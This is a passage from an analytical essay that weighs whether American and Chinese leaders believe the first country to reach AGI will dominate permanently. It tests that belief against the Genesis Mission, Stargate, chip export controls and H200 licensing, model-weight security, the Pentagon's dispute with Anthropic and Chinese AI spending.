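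He also complained that the commissioners were careless. They refer to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describe OpenAI, a company, as a model. These errors aren't evidence about China, but the problem he found in the definition of AGI is more serious. A system as good as people and one that surpasses the best of them at everything are different goals, possibly years apart, and a government that set out to win this race would need to know which goal counted as winning.

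The commission's members receive classified briefings from intelligence agencies and can put what they learn in a secret annex, so perhaps the evidence exists and Lovely could not see it. Kuiken's account makes this less likely. He told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than they thought. This is a reasonable precaution, and DeepSeek did surprise many Americans two months after the report came out. But the same argument would apply whatever China was doing, so it isn't evidence that China was racing.

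### Gwern's question

Lovely later added a long comment by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that mostly strengthens his case. Gwern passes on the impressions of Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West and had recently talked to investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race. The people he met were quietly confident that if the Americans achieved something important, China could copy it a few years later and make more money from it. Nobody wanted to spend a billion dollars on training a single model without enthusiastic support from China's top leaders.

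This is second-hand evidence from 2024, and Hsu was not describing a conversation with Xi. If he was right, Chinese officials thought they could catch up, which is consistent with the middle claim. Hsu also thought that Chinese scientists were extremely good at following up a discovery once the government gave them a clear target. An American Manhattan Project might provide such a target.

Gwern then asks what the United States would do after winning. Suppose it reaches AGI a year before China, and Xi responds with a crash programme of his own. During that year, the United States could try to sabotage Chinese laboratories by hacking, threaten air strikes, sell China the technology, or enjoy faster economic growth until China caught up. Gwern doubts that the people calling for a race have chosen among these options, and the commission's recommendation doesn't cover what to do after acquiring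 AGI.

The commission's proposal falls short of the strong claim. Being first brings lasting dominance only if the winner uses its lead to stop everyone else, or if the lead grows so fast that nobody can follow. The commissioners do not argue that the AGI itself would make the lead unassailable within the year, as a believer in very fast self-improvement could argue. Their historical model does not support the strong claim either. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, did not use them to stop the Soviet programme, and lost its monopoly in 1949.

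### The Genesis Mission

Two years after the commission reported, the United States has no public programme to build AGI. But Trump launched another public programme, the Genesis Mission, by executive order on 24 November 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he writes that America is in a race for global dominance in AI and needs an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

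Trump ordered a programme to use AI in science. He told the Department of Energy to combine government data, supercomputers and AI models in one platform, on which researchers can test hypotheses and automate experiments. He names fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy, critical materials and chips, but never mentions AGI. He also wants AI to be developed faster and used more widely, so some of the work could advance AI itself. But he gave the department 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem, and only as far as existing funds allowed.

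The Genesis Mission had no defined budget when Trump announced it, according to Scientific American. In July 2026 the administration put federal commitments at more than $5 billion, from more than 15 agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists the agencies' areas of work, including chronic disease, childhood cancer, the electricity grid and faster design of weapons parts. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 awards, the largest of which is $60 million over three years for nuclear energy. Universities lead 168 of the projects and companies lead 19.

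Much of the $5 billion is also promised for later years or may not be cash. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reported that the Energy Department was providing over $250 million in research awards, while the Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from the next. The White House counts datasets and research facilities among the agencies' contributions. Outside partners offered another $800 million or more, some of it perhaps in kind, as with Google's $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits.

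Genesis has also had to compete for money in a way the Manhattan Project did not. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reported that agencies leading the work on AI faced significant budget cuts. For 2026 Trump had proposed less research funding for the Energy Department, NASA, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, and more for the Pentagon. House appropriators support Genesis but want more detail on its costs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has had to deny that his office is diverting other research money to it.

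*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes his goal as doubling scientific productivity within a decade, or growth of about 7% a year. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but much too low a target for a leader who expected AGI to take over most research within a few years. Because officials like targets they can meet, this is only mild evidence that he doesn't expect that.

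The newer term "super intelligence" makes Genesis sound closer to the commission's idea than it is. In October 2026, the Department of Energy announced awards that brought the first year's total to 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The announcement's title uses the term only because it is the White House's new name for AI. Trump had ordered agencies to adopt it a week earlier and given his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

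### The size of the gap

Stargate, the other large undertaking of these years, is a private venture to build data centres for OpenAI. Its first backers were OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025, and OpenAI said the partners intended to invest $500 billion over four years.

Sums from different decades are hard to compare, so the table also gives each one as a share of American GDP. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service calculated the shares for the two older programmes. The others are rough calculations that assume a GDP of $31 trillion.

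| Programme | Years | Cost in dollars of the time | Share of US GDP in one year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | 0.4% at its peak | Congressional Research Service |
| Apollo | 1960–73 | $19.4 billion | 0.4% at its peak | Congressional Research Service |
| Genesis Mission | Commitments as of July 2026 | Over $5 billion | About 0.02%, if spent in a single year | White House |
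| Stargate | 2025–28 (planned) | $500 billion | 0.4%, if spread evenly | OpenAI |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | 2025 | About $400 billion | 1.3% | Company accounts |

To match the Manhattan Project's peak, the government would have to spend about $125 billion in one year, roughly 25 times everything it has announced for Genesis. The companies spent more than that in 2025. Their total includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres in other countries, but even half of it would be a larger share of the economy than the bomb or the Moon landing took.

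The armed forces and intelligence agencies also buy AI outside Genesis, partly in secret. The Manhattan Project was so secret that Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. A small AGI project could certainly be hidden in the same way. But somebody would probably notice one that took the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project, because it would cost more than the entire American intelligence budget and need huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers, as well as enough electricity for a city.

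The older programmes also differed in who owned the results. As Kuiken points out, the Manhattan Project and Apollo relied on contracts with industry, which did much of the work, but the government owned the bombs and the plants that made the uranium and plutonium. NASA likewise ran the Moon landings, and did so publicly because Kennedy wanted the prestige. Today's most advanced AI models belong to companies, which sell access to customers around the world.

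### Disbelief or delegation

The lack of a state programme could mean that American leaders don't hold the strong claim, or that they do but think private companies are already doing the work. Trump's appearance at the Stargate announcement fits the second explanation. So do Vance's remarks in September 2026. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

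Private spending makes the government's inaction much less informative. In the earlier example with invented numbers, inaction in a country that could afford a huge programme lowered the chance that its leader held the strong claim from 30% to about 10%. But if companies are already spending more than the Manhattan Project cost, perhaps 70% of leaders who hold the claim would leave the work to them, as would 90% of those who don't. The estimate then falls only to 25%.

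Leaders may also be slow to act. Albert Einstein's warning about atomic bombs reached Franklin Roosevelt in October 1939, but the first research grant was $6,000 and the army did not take charge until 1942. So two years without a crash programme for AGI is too short a time to prove that nobody in the White House took the commission's argument seriously.

The two explanations make different predictions when the companies' interests conflict with the government's. The call for a slowdown by Amodei and other company heads in September 2026 should have alarmed a president who believed the strong claim and was counting on these companies. Trump dismissed the idea, and three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep America in the lead, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force'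 AI task force* (2026). He did not announce a state programme that could carry on if the companies stopped. This is only slight evidence against the strong claim, because the companies had not slowed down.

A DX rating would reveal more about the administration's beliefs than another large announcement. Companies can raise money without the government's help, but they cannot move their orders ahead of the Pentagon's without it. An administration that delayed submarines or missiles so that AI developers could get equipment sooner would be giving up something it valued. A rating would not settle the matter, though, because someone who held the middle claim might also accept such delays for a while.

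A collapse in private investment would be a better test. An administration that believed the strong claim would have to keep the most advanced AI research going with public money, even if AI products were losing money and voters were tired of data centres. An administration that saw AI as a valuable industry might also step in, to protect banks, jobs or the stock market, so the purpose of the spending would reveal more than the rescue itself. If it rescued the companies' lenders but let the largest training projects stop, that would be hard to reconcile with a belief that the first country to reach AGI will permanently dominate the rest.

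## What American chip policy and treatment of AI companies show

If American leaders believed the strong claim, they would try hard to deny China computing power, because advanced chips are the ingredient of AI that Washington can most easily withhold. They would also guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because a thief who copied them would have the model without paying to train it. And they would accept large economic losses to do both, because no export earnings could make up for permanent domination by a rival.

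The middle claim can justify the same steps, so a better test of what a leader believes is what they would accept in exchange for relaxing them. A leader who expects a large but temporary advantage can reasonably trade some of it for minerals or lower tariffs, but one who expects the winner to soon dominate permanently should almost never do so.

### From the first controls to the diffusion rule

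On 7 October 2022, three weeks after Sullivan called for the largest possible lead in chips, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, supercomputer parts and the tools for making advanced chips. A year later it closed several loopholes with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* expresses the middle claim when it describes the aim as limiting Beijing's ability to buy or make high-end chips "critical for military advantage".

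The controls cost American companies less than one might expect, given that China had usually provided between a fifth and a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia kept selling weaker chips there, and customers elsewhere wanted more of its best chips than it could make. A government could therefore impose controls like these without believing that AI would be strategically decisive.

In its last week in office, the Biden administration came closest to acting as a believer in the strong claim would. On 15 January 2025 it published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, China and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none, and most others, including India and Poland, faced limits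 on quantity. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced "closed" models, those whose developers had not published the weights.

The rule would have cost American companies sales all over the world and annoyed many friendly governments, but Biden's officials would not have had to deal with the consequences. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reported that exporters did not have to comply with most of the changes until 15 May 2025, almost four months after Biden left office. The rule is therefore weaker evidence of what his officials believed than it would have been if they had faced the consequences themselves.

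The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and American allies had protested it. The decision suited Sacks, who had opposed the rule and defined winning as market share. It also removed the planned limits on chip sales to countries such as Malaysia, where Chinese companies were renting American computing power.

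### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market, reducing its performance to comply with the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. This stopped the sales, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant the licences after all. The next month, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China.

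Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal on CNBC in July. He said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also connected the decision to a deal in which China would supply magnets made from rare earths, metals that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Someone who believed the strong claim could perhaps have accepted the reversal, since the H20 was poorly suited to training the largest models.

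The next decision is harder to explain that way. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the government received 25% of the revenue. BIS measures chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second by the length of the numbers it works with. The H200 scores about 15,800, so by this measure it is more than six times as powerful as the H20, which scores about 2,400. Trump continued to withhold Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation.

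The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms on 15 January. Officials had previously started from a presumption that they would refuse such sales. They would now consider each application on its merits if the seller met several conditions:

- American customers must not have to wait longer for their own chips, and the sales must not use up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
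- Total shipments of a chip to China must not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen the people who use the chips, including those who connect remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave for China.

The day before, Trump had imposed a 25% tariff on such chips. Since Nvidia has them made in Taiwan, the government could collect its share when they arrived in the United States for testing.

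Under the second condition, China could receive one H200 for every two that American customers bought. A leader who thought compute would determine who ruled the world would be unlikely to consider this safe, although American companies were by then mostly buying newer chips. BIS said the conditions should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This is a policy of staying ahead, which fits the middle claim.

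A president could believe that the first country to reach superintelligence takes everything and still allow H200 sales, but only if he were very confident in the size of the American lead. If he thought the United States led "by a lot", he might consider the sales harmless, since the country needs only to arrive first. Vance, however, had put the lead at a year or two. A leader who accepted that estimate and held this belief would have been risking the country's independence to let Nvidia sell an older chip.

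### What China could buy and what it got

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing figures that the government normally keeps secret. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of firms allegedly linked to the Chinese military.

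For comparison, Elon Musk's xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia chips that each had about the same processing power as an H200. It was then among the largest AI training systems in the world. If most of the approved chips were H200s, Chinese companies could have built several systems of that size. BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies had asked to sell. However, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

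In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that the number of licensed buyers was growing but that both governments were still scrutinising deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China was issuing its own import licences case by case, and that the first H200s imported under them reached ByteDance and Tencent in August.

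Sales then rose briefly. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter but had since stopped shipping them. If each chip cost $25,000 to $30,000, which is a rough guess, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of what BIS had approved.

The approvals are better evidence of what American leaders believe than the low deliveries are, because they show what the administration was willing to let China have. The low deliveries reflect Beijing's decisions more than Washington's. American officials may have guessed that China would refuse many of the chips, because it had already discouraged its companies from buying the H20. In that case the approvals were less risky than they look. But officials who were counting on a refusal would have had no reason to hurry the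 approvals.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again. Companies may not sell their most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies. Data centres that already supply it have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the chips are for American companies there.

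Morrison Foerster put the threshold for "significant" compute at 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H200s. BIS had approved almost 200 times as many chips for Tencent alone. This may be less inconsistent than it looks, because the overseas data centres could contain Blackwell chips, which Tencent could not buy for use in China.

BIS wrote that it wanted to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. It listed the dangers as better weapons, cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation. A rival could pose all these dangers while behind the United States in AI, so worrying about them doesn't require believing that AI leadership is strategically decisive. BIS also exempted recommendation systems, such as those that choose social media posts for users. This exemption makes the controls easier to evade because the same chips can train other models,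 though a data centre may need a licence if it later changes how it uses them.

The administration also took a long time to act. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an AP report, notes that Representative Michael Lawler had introduced a bill against remote access in 2025 and warned Congress that China could reach American technology "through the cloud". The diffusion rule would have limited how many chips some of these countries could buy, but Trump's officials had withdrawn it a year and a half earlier. They then left companies unsure which older restrictions still applied. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement still covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Leaders who expected the race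 to end in permanent dominance within a few years would probably have closed these gaps sooner.

### Disagreement inside the administration

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A department rarely tells the public that other officials wrote its rules.

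The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments, according to ABC News. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and added, "I understand both sides of it." The Commerce and Justice departments responded that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company the following month.

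If Trump was right, Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have let suspected smuggling continue to protect a trade truce. Trump found this understandable, but someone who held the strong claim would not. Trump may, however, have been guessing or making excuses for a colleague. Nothing in his account suggests that Bessent and Lutnick disagree about how powerful AI will become. They may differ only over how much trouble with Beijing a chip restriction is worth.

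Whoever decided on the November rule accepted some risk. The administration released it on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response. This is some evidence that the rule's supporters think AI matters more than a smooth summit. The evidence is weaker because the timing could also have been a negotiating tactic, since a new restriction gives a president something to offer to suspend.

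### Why sell chips to a rival?

Officials most openly defended selling chips as a way to keep China dependent on American technology. Lutnick spoke of addiction, and Krishnan of taking revenue from Huawei. This reasoning fits the middle claim well. It fits the strong claim only if the decisive moment is far off, because a Chinese company can train models on an H200 as soon as it arrives, while weakening Huawei would take years. It also does not explain the November rule well, since renting out chips abroad makes customers dependent too, and Washington can cut off a renter far more easily than it can recover a chip already in China.

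The best evidence for bargaining comes from a different restriction. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls on blacklisted companies to other firms they owned. China responded with broad new controls on rare earths, and Trump and Xi agreed on a truce at the end of October. BIS then suspended its ownership rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security 2025). Shortly before the suspension ran out, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. The administration was clearly willing to set aside a technology restriction for the sake of the truce.

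A leader who believed the strong claim might still trade chips for rare earths under pressure. American manufacturers need rare earths, and a long shortage could slow the production of weapons and perhaps of equipment for data centres. But such a leader would try to offer something else first, such as lower tariffs. If Trump did offer H200s for minerals, he probably saw AI as one important interest among several, or as an advantage that the United States could safely reduce a little. Lutnick's remark about magnets supports the view that H20 sales were part of a trade for minerals, but it does not show that Trump approved the H200 for the same reason.

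Revenue by itself is a poor explanation for allowing the sales. The government's 25% share of $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China is $600 million, or about 45 minutes of federal spending. Nobody who held either the middle or the strong claim would give up an advantage over China for that. The sales also mattered little to Nvidia, making up about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue it reported for the quarter. The government's share may have been more useful politically, because Trump could present the sales as a good deal for taxpayers.

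Lobbying could explain why the administration kept changing its mind. Nvidia had argued openly against the controls, and it could hope for much larger Chinese sales than it eventually got. But even if lobbying worked, Trump's reasons for approving the sales would still bear on what he believed about AI. Nvidia may have persuaded him that the chips were harmless or that selling them would weaken Huawei, in which case he could approve the sales and still think AI just as important. If he approved them as a favour to a company he liked, he almost certainly did not believe that the sales might lead to the United States losing its independence.

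None of these explanations excludes the others, and all but revenue are easy to reconcile with the middle claim. A rough calculation can combine the evidence from the sales and the later restrictions. Suppose again that we start with a 30% probability that a leader holds the strong claim, 50% for the middle claim and 20% for the weak claim. Suppose also that leaders holding these claims would approve sales like these with probabilities of 15%, 45% and 70% respectively, and would issue something like the November rule with probabilities of 70%, 60% and 20%. After both decisions, the estimates would be about 16% for the strong claim, 69% for the middle claim and 14% for the weak claim. The inputs are invented, and the calculation treats a divided administration as one person. But it shows how a policy that looks incoherent could come from leaders who do have a view about AI. Someone who thinks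 AI brings a large but not permanent advantage has reasons both to restrict chips and to sell some of them.

### Guarding model weights

The protection of model weights is in one respect a better test of the strong claim than chip policy, because the government can protect weights without giving up exports to China. If a small lead could grow into lasting dominance, a single theft of the leading model might give that dominance to someone else. We would expect a government that believed this to set security standards for the leading laboratories and check that the laboratories met them.

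The Trump administration has removed the only export control written for model weights, which the diffusion rule had created. Morrison Foerster reported that BIS deleted it in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted overseas data centres. The deletion has a limited effect because American companies were not planning to send their best models to China, and stealing them is still a crime. The control would mainly have affected companies that wanted to keep weights in data centres abroad, where they might be easier to steal.

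The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other departments to work with AI developers against hackers and disloyal employees, but it sets no security requirements. It also encourages American developers to publish the weights of some models, which anyone can then download and run, including companies in China. Publishing weights helps spread American technology, which makes sense if winning means gaining market share. A believer in the strong claim could support publishing older or weaker models, but would worry that Chinese researchers might learn from them.

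The administration may be doing more in secret, for example by warning companies about particular spies. It also dislikes regulating AI companies, and it may trust them to protect their most valuable property. But a company bears only part of the country's loss from a theft, so a government that held even the middle claim would have a reason to demand more security than a company would choose to pay for. The lack of a public requirement is therefore evidence that officials don't hold the strong claim, but it may also mean that they haven't thought through what their statements about the race imply.

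### The Anthropic designation

In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, as a supply-chain risk. The label allows the Pentagon to keep a supplier's products out of its contracts. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

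Courts have disagreed about whether the government could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked for a new hearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

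At first sight, the designation is evidence that American leaders do not think the country's future depends on its lead in AI, because they are treating one of the companies responsible for that lead as a danger. The designation threatens Anthropic's business with the government and defence contractors, and it keeps some of the best American models from the people who would have to fight a war with China. If officials were also punishing the company for its opinions, as the California court concluded about the parallel designation, then they put a political quarrel ahead of military strength.

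But a government that believed the strong claim could also make this decision. A president who thought AI would soon determine which country dominates might find it intolerable for a private company to set conditions on how the armed forces use it. He might also accept losing one supplier if several others had models almost as good. The designation would then show how much the government cared about controlling AI.

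The Pentagon's choice of remedy makes this less convincing. The Defense Production Act gives the president broad powers over companies whose products the country needs for its defence. A government that thought Anthropic's models might be decisive could have tried to use that law to obtain them without restrictions, even at the risk of losing in court. The designation instead pushes the models out of military use and leaves Anthropic free to develop more powerful ones and sell them to other customers. This is how a government might treat a difficult contractor it can replace. It also fits the middle claim, that the armed forces need good AI but can do without any one company's version.

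## What Chinese spending, chip policy and limits on know-how show

If Xi Jinping believed that the first country to reach some level of AI would permanently dominate the others, and that this would happen within a few years, his government would have strong reasons to buy every advanced chip it could, pay for the largest training runs itself and keep the results secret. In fact, it has kept hundreds of thousands of American chips out of the mainland and let companies publish some of their best models. But it has also begun to guard AI researchers and companies more closely, and a patient government that believed in permanent dominance might do all of these things.

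### How much China spends

*Examining China's AI Financing*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in September 2026, gives the most detailed recent estimate of Chinese spending. It covers 13 firms, including internet companies, telecom operators, AI laboratories and data-centre owners. Rhodium expects AI infrastructure spending to reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure. It puts American data-centre investment at around $800 billion.

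The gap is still large as a share of GDP, at roughly 0.6% for China and about 2.6% for the United States. But 0.6% is more than the Manhattan Project's peak share of American GDP, so Chinese spending is low only compared with American spending.

Other estimates put the gap anywhere from moderate to enormous, depending on what they count. Goldman Sachs compared capital spending by the largest internet and cloud companies, in figures reported in Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*. It warned that this comparison understates Chinese computing power, because data centres are much cheaper to build in China and the government pays for many of them. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks the data centres, covering more than 1,000 facilities. The research firm BMI looked only at private investment in AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Resolve in the AI Race* (2026).

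| Measure | China | United States | China as a share of the US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure spending, 2026 | $139 billion | About $800 billion | 17% | Rhodium Group |
| Capital spending of the largest internet and cloud companies, 2026 | $100 billion (four companies) | Over $750 billion (five companies) | 13% | Wallstreetcn |
| Private investment in AI | – | – | 4% | ChinaTechNews |
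| Data-centre capacity, mid-2025 | – | – | 60% | Wallstreetcn |
| Data-centre capacity, 2026 | Over 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | 43% | Everlyn and colleagues |

None of these figures is precise. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. Capacity in gigawatts is also a poor measure of computing power for AI, because it includes data centres that do ordinary computing. China has many half-empty data centres but a shortage of AI capacity, and Chinese chips generally do less work per unit of electricity than Nvidia's best. But Chinese companies also rent hundreds of thousands of processors from Western cloud providers, which are not included in counts of data centres in China. China probably spends between an eighth and a fifth as much as the United States, and has less than half as much computing power for AI.

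The trend is also uncertain. The investment bank Jefferies calculated that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 105% more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a faster rise than at the big American cloud companies. But over the previous four quarters combined, Chinese spending grew by 30% and American spending by 76%.

### What the government pays for

Most of this money belongs to companies, so it is weak evidence of what the Politburo believes. The government's own money goes largely to chips and infrastructure. In 2024 it set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan. Its national AI investment fund followed in January 2025 with $8.4 billion, according to Newsmax (2025), which summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report. That is about 60 billion yuan, less than a fifth of the chip fund. Rhodium expects that even if the state invested more aggressively, it would still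 focus on chips rather than on the laboratories that build the most advanced models.

The largest sum is for computing networks, including data centres. According to Goldman, policymakers plan to invest 2 trillion yuan in them between 2026 and 2030, or about 400 billion yuan ($60 billion) a year. This is many times what Washington has committed to its Genesis Mission, and it shows that China's leaders are willing to spend public money on AI at a scale that American leaders have so far left to companies. But hospitals, factories and city governments can use these networks too, not only AI laboratories, so a leader who cared only about economic growth might also build them.

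In August 2025, China's State Council issued the AI Plus Initiative, which sets targets for how widely people use AI. The council aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and "intelligent terminals" (devices such as phones and computers with AI built in) by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, it aims for China to be an "intelligent" economy and society. The council also asks for better underlying models, but it sets no date for AGI or for overtaking the United States. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official, told the *Journal* that Beijing treats AI as something to exploit "here and now".

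Adoption targets make sense for a government that holds the middle claim and expects most of the advantage to come from spreading AI through the economy. But reading the targets this way assumes that adoption and AGI are separate goals, and some specialists think they are not separate in China.

### AGI research in Wuhan

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou 2025), a CSET study, describes state-funded institutes that are trying to reach AGI by a different route from the American laboratories. Their approach, called embodiment, is to have an AI system learn by acting in a real or simulated environment as well as from stored text and images. On this view, every factory or hospital that adopts AI also becomes a place where it can learn.

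Two groups are testing the idea in Wuhan, an industrial and university city in central China. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI", which would first bring AI into the city's industries. In 2022 Peking University led the creation of a second institute. Its chief scientist is Zhu Songchun, who also founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

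Zhu's group is using data on individuals, groups and public services to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society with millions of simulated people. He has said it could help officials spot social problems early and manage very large cities, for example by monitoring how people move around. The developers also expect AI systems to become more intelligent by interacting inside it. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, included work of this kind in a guide for AGI projects.

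So the Chinese state funds AGI research, and at least Zhu means AGI in the English sense. Hannas and colleagues go further and call AGI a goal of the national government. The Wuhan projects alone can't establish this, because research institutes often have more ambitious aims than the officials who fund them, and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI.

The computing power involved is also small. In September 2024, the Wuhan AI Computing Center had 400 petaflops (400,000 trillion calculations a second). Nvidia's H200 chip does about one petaflop at the precision commonly used for training, so the centre had the power of about 400 H200s if its figure uses the same precision. All of Wuhan's computing centres together were due to reach the equivalent of about 30,000 H200s in 2025, while xAI's Colossus had opened in 2024 with 100,000 comparable chips.

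The researchers could reply that their method needs less compute, as Zhu's slogan "small data, big tasks" suggests. Still, a government that expected the work in Wuhan to decide the balance of power would probably have given it more chips. A government might well fund several small projects like this if it thought AGI was distant and did not know which method would work. Hannas and colleagues note that China also funds approaches based on neuroscience, which most Western AGI developers have set aside.

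### Turning away American chips

Chinese regulators began to resist American chips weeks after the Trump administration agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 again. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. In August officials pressed companies to avoid it, and in September they told the largest companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. By November they were reportedly requiring new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

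Trump then offered the much more powerful H200. Five months later, Nvidia had earned nothing from it in China, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported a partial change in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be under 200,000 chips, while a single data centre can hold more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

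The first deliveries were small, at about 10,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators wanted companies to keep the rest of their chips outside the mainland and said the chips could go to Hong Kong. But Hong Kong cannot supply enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

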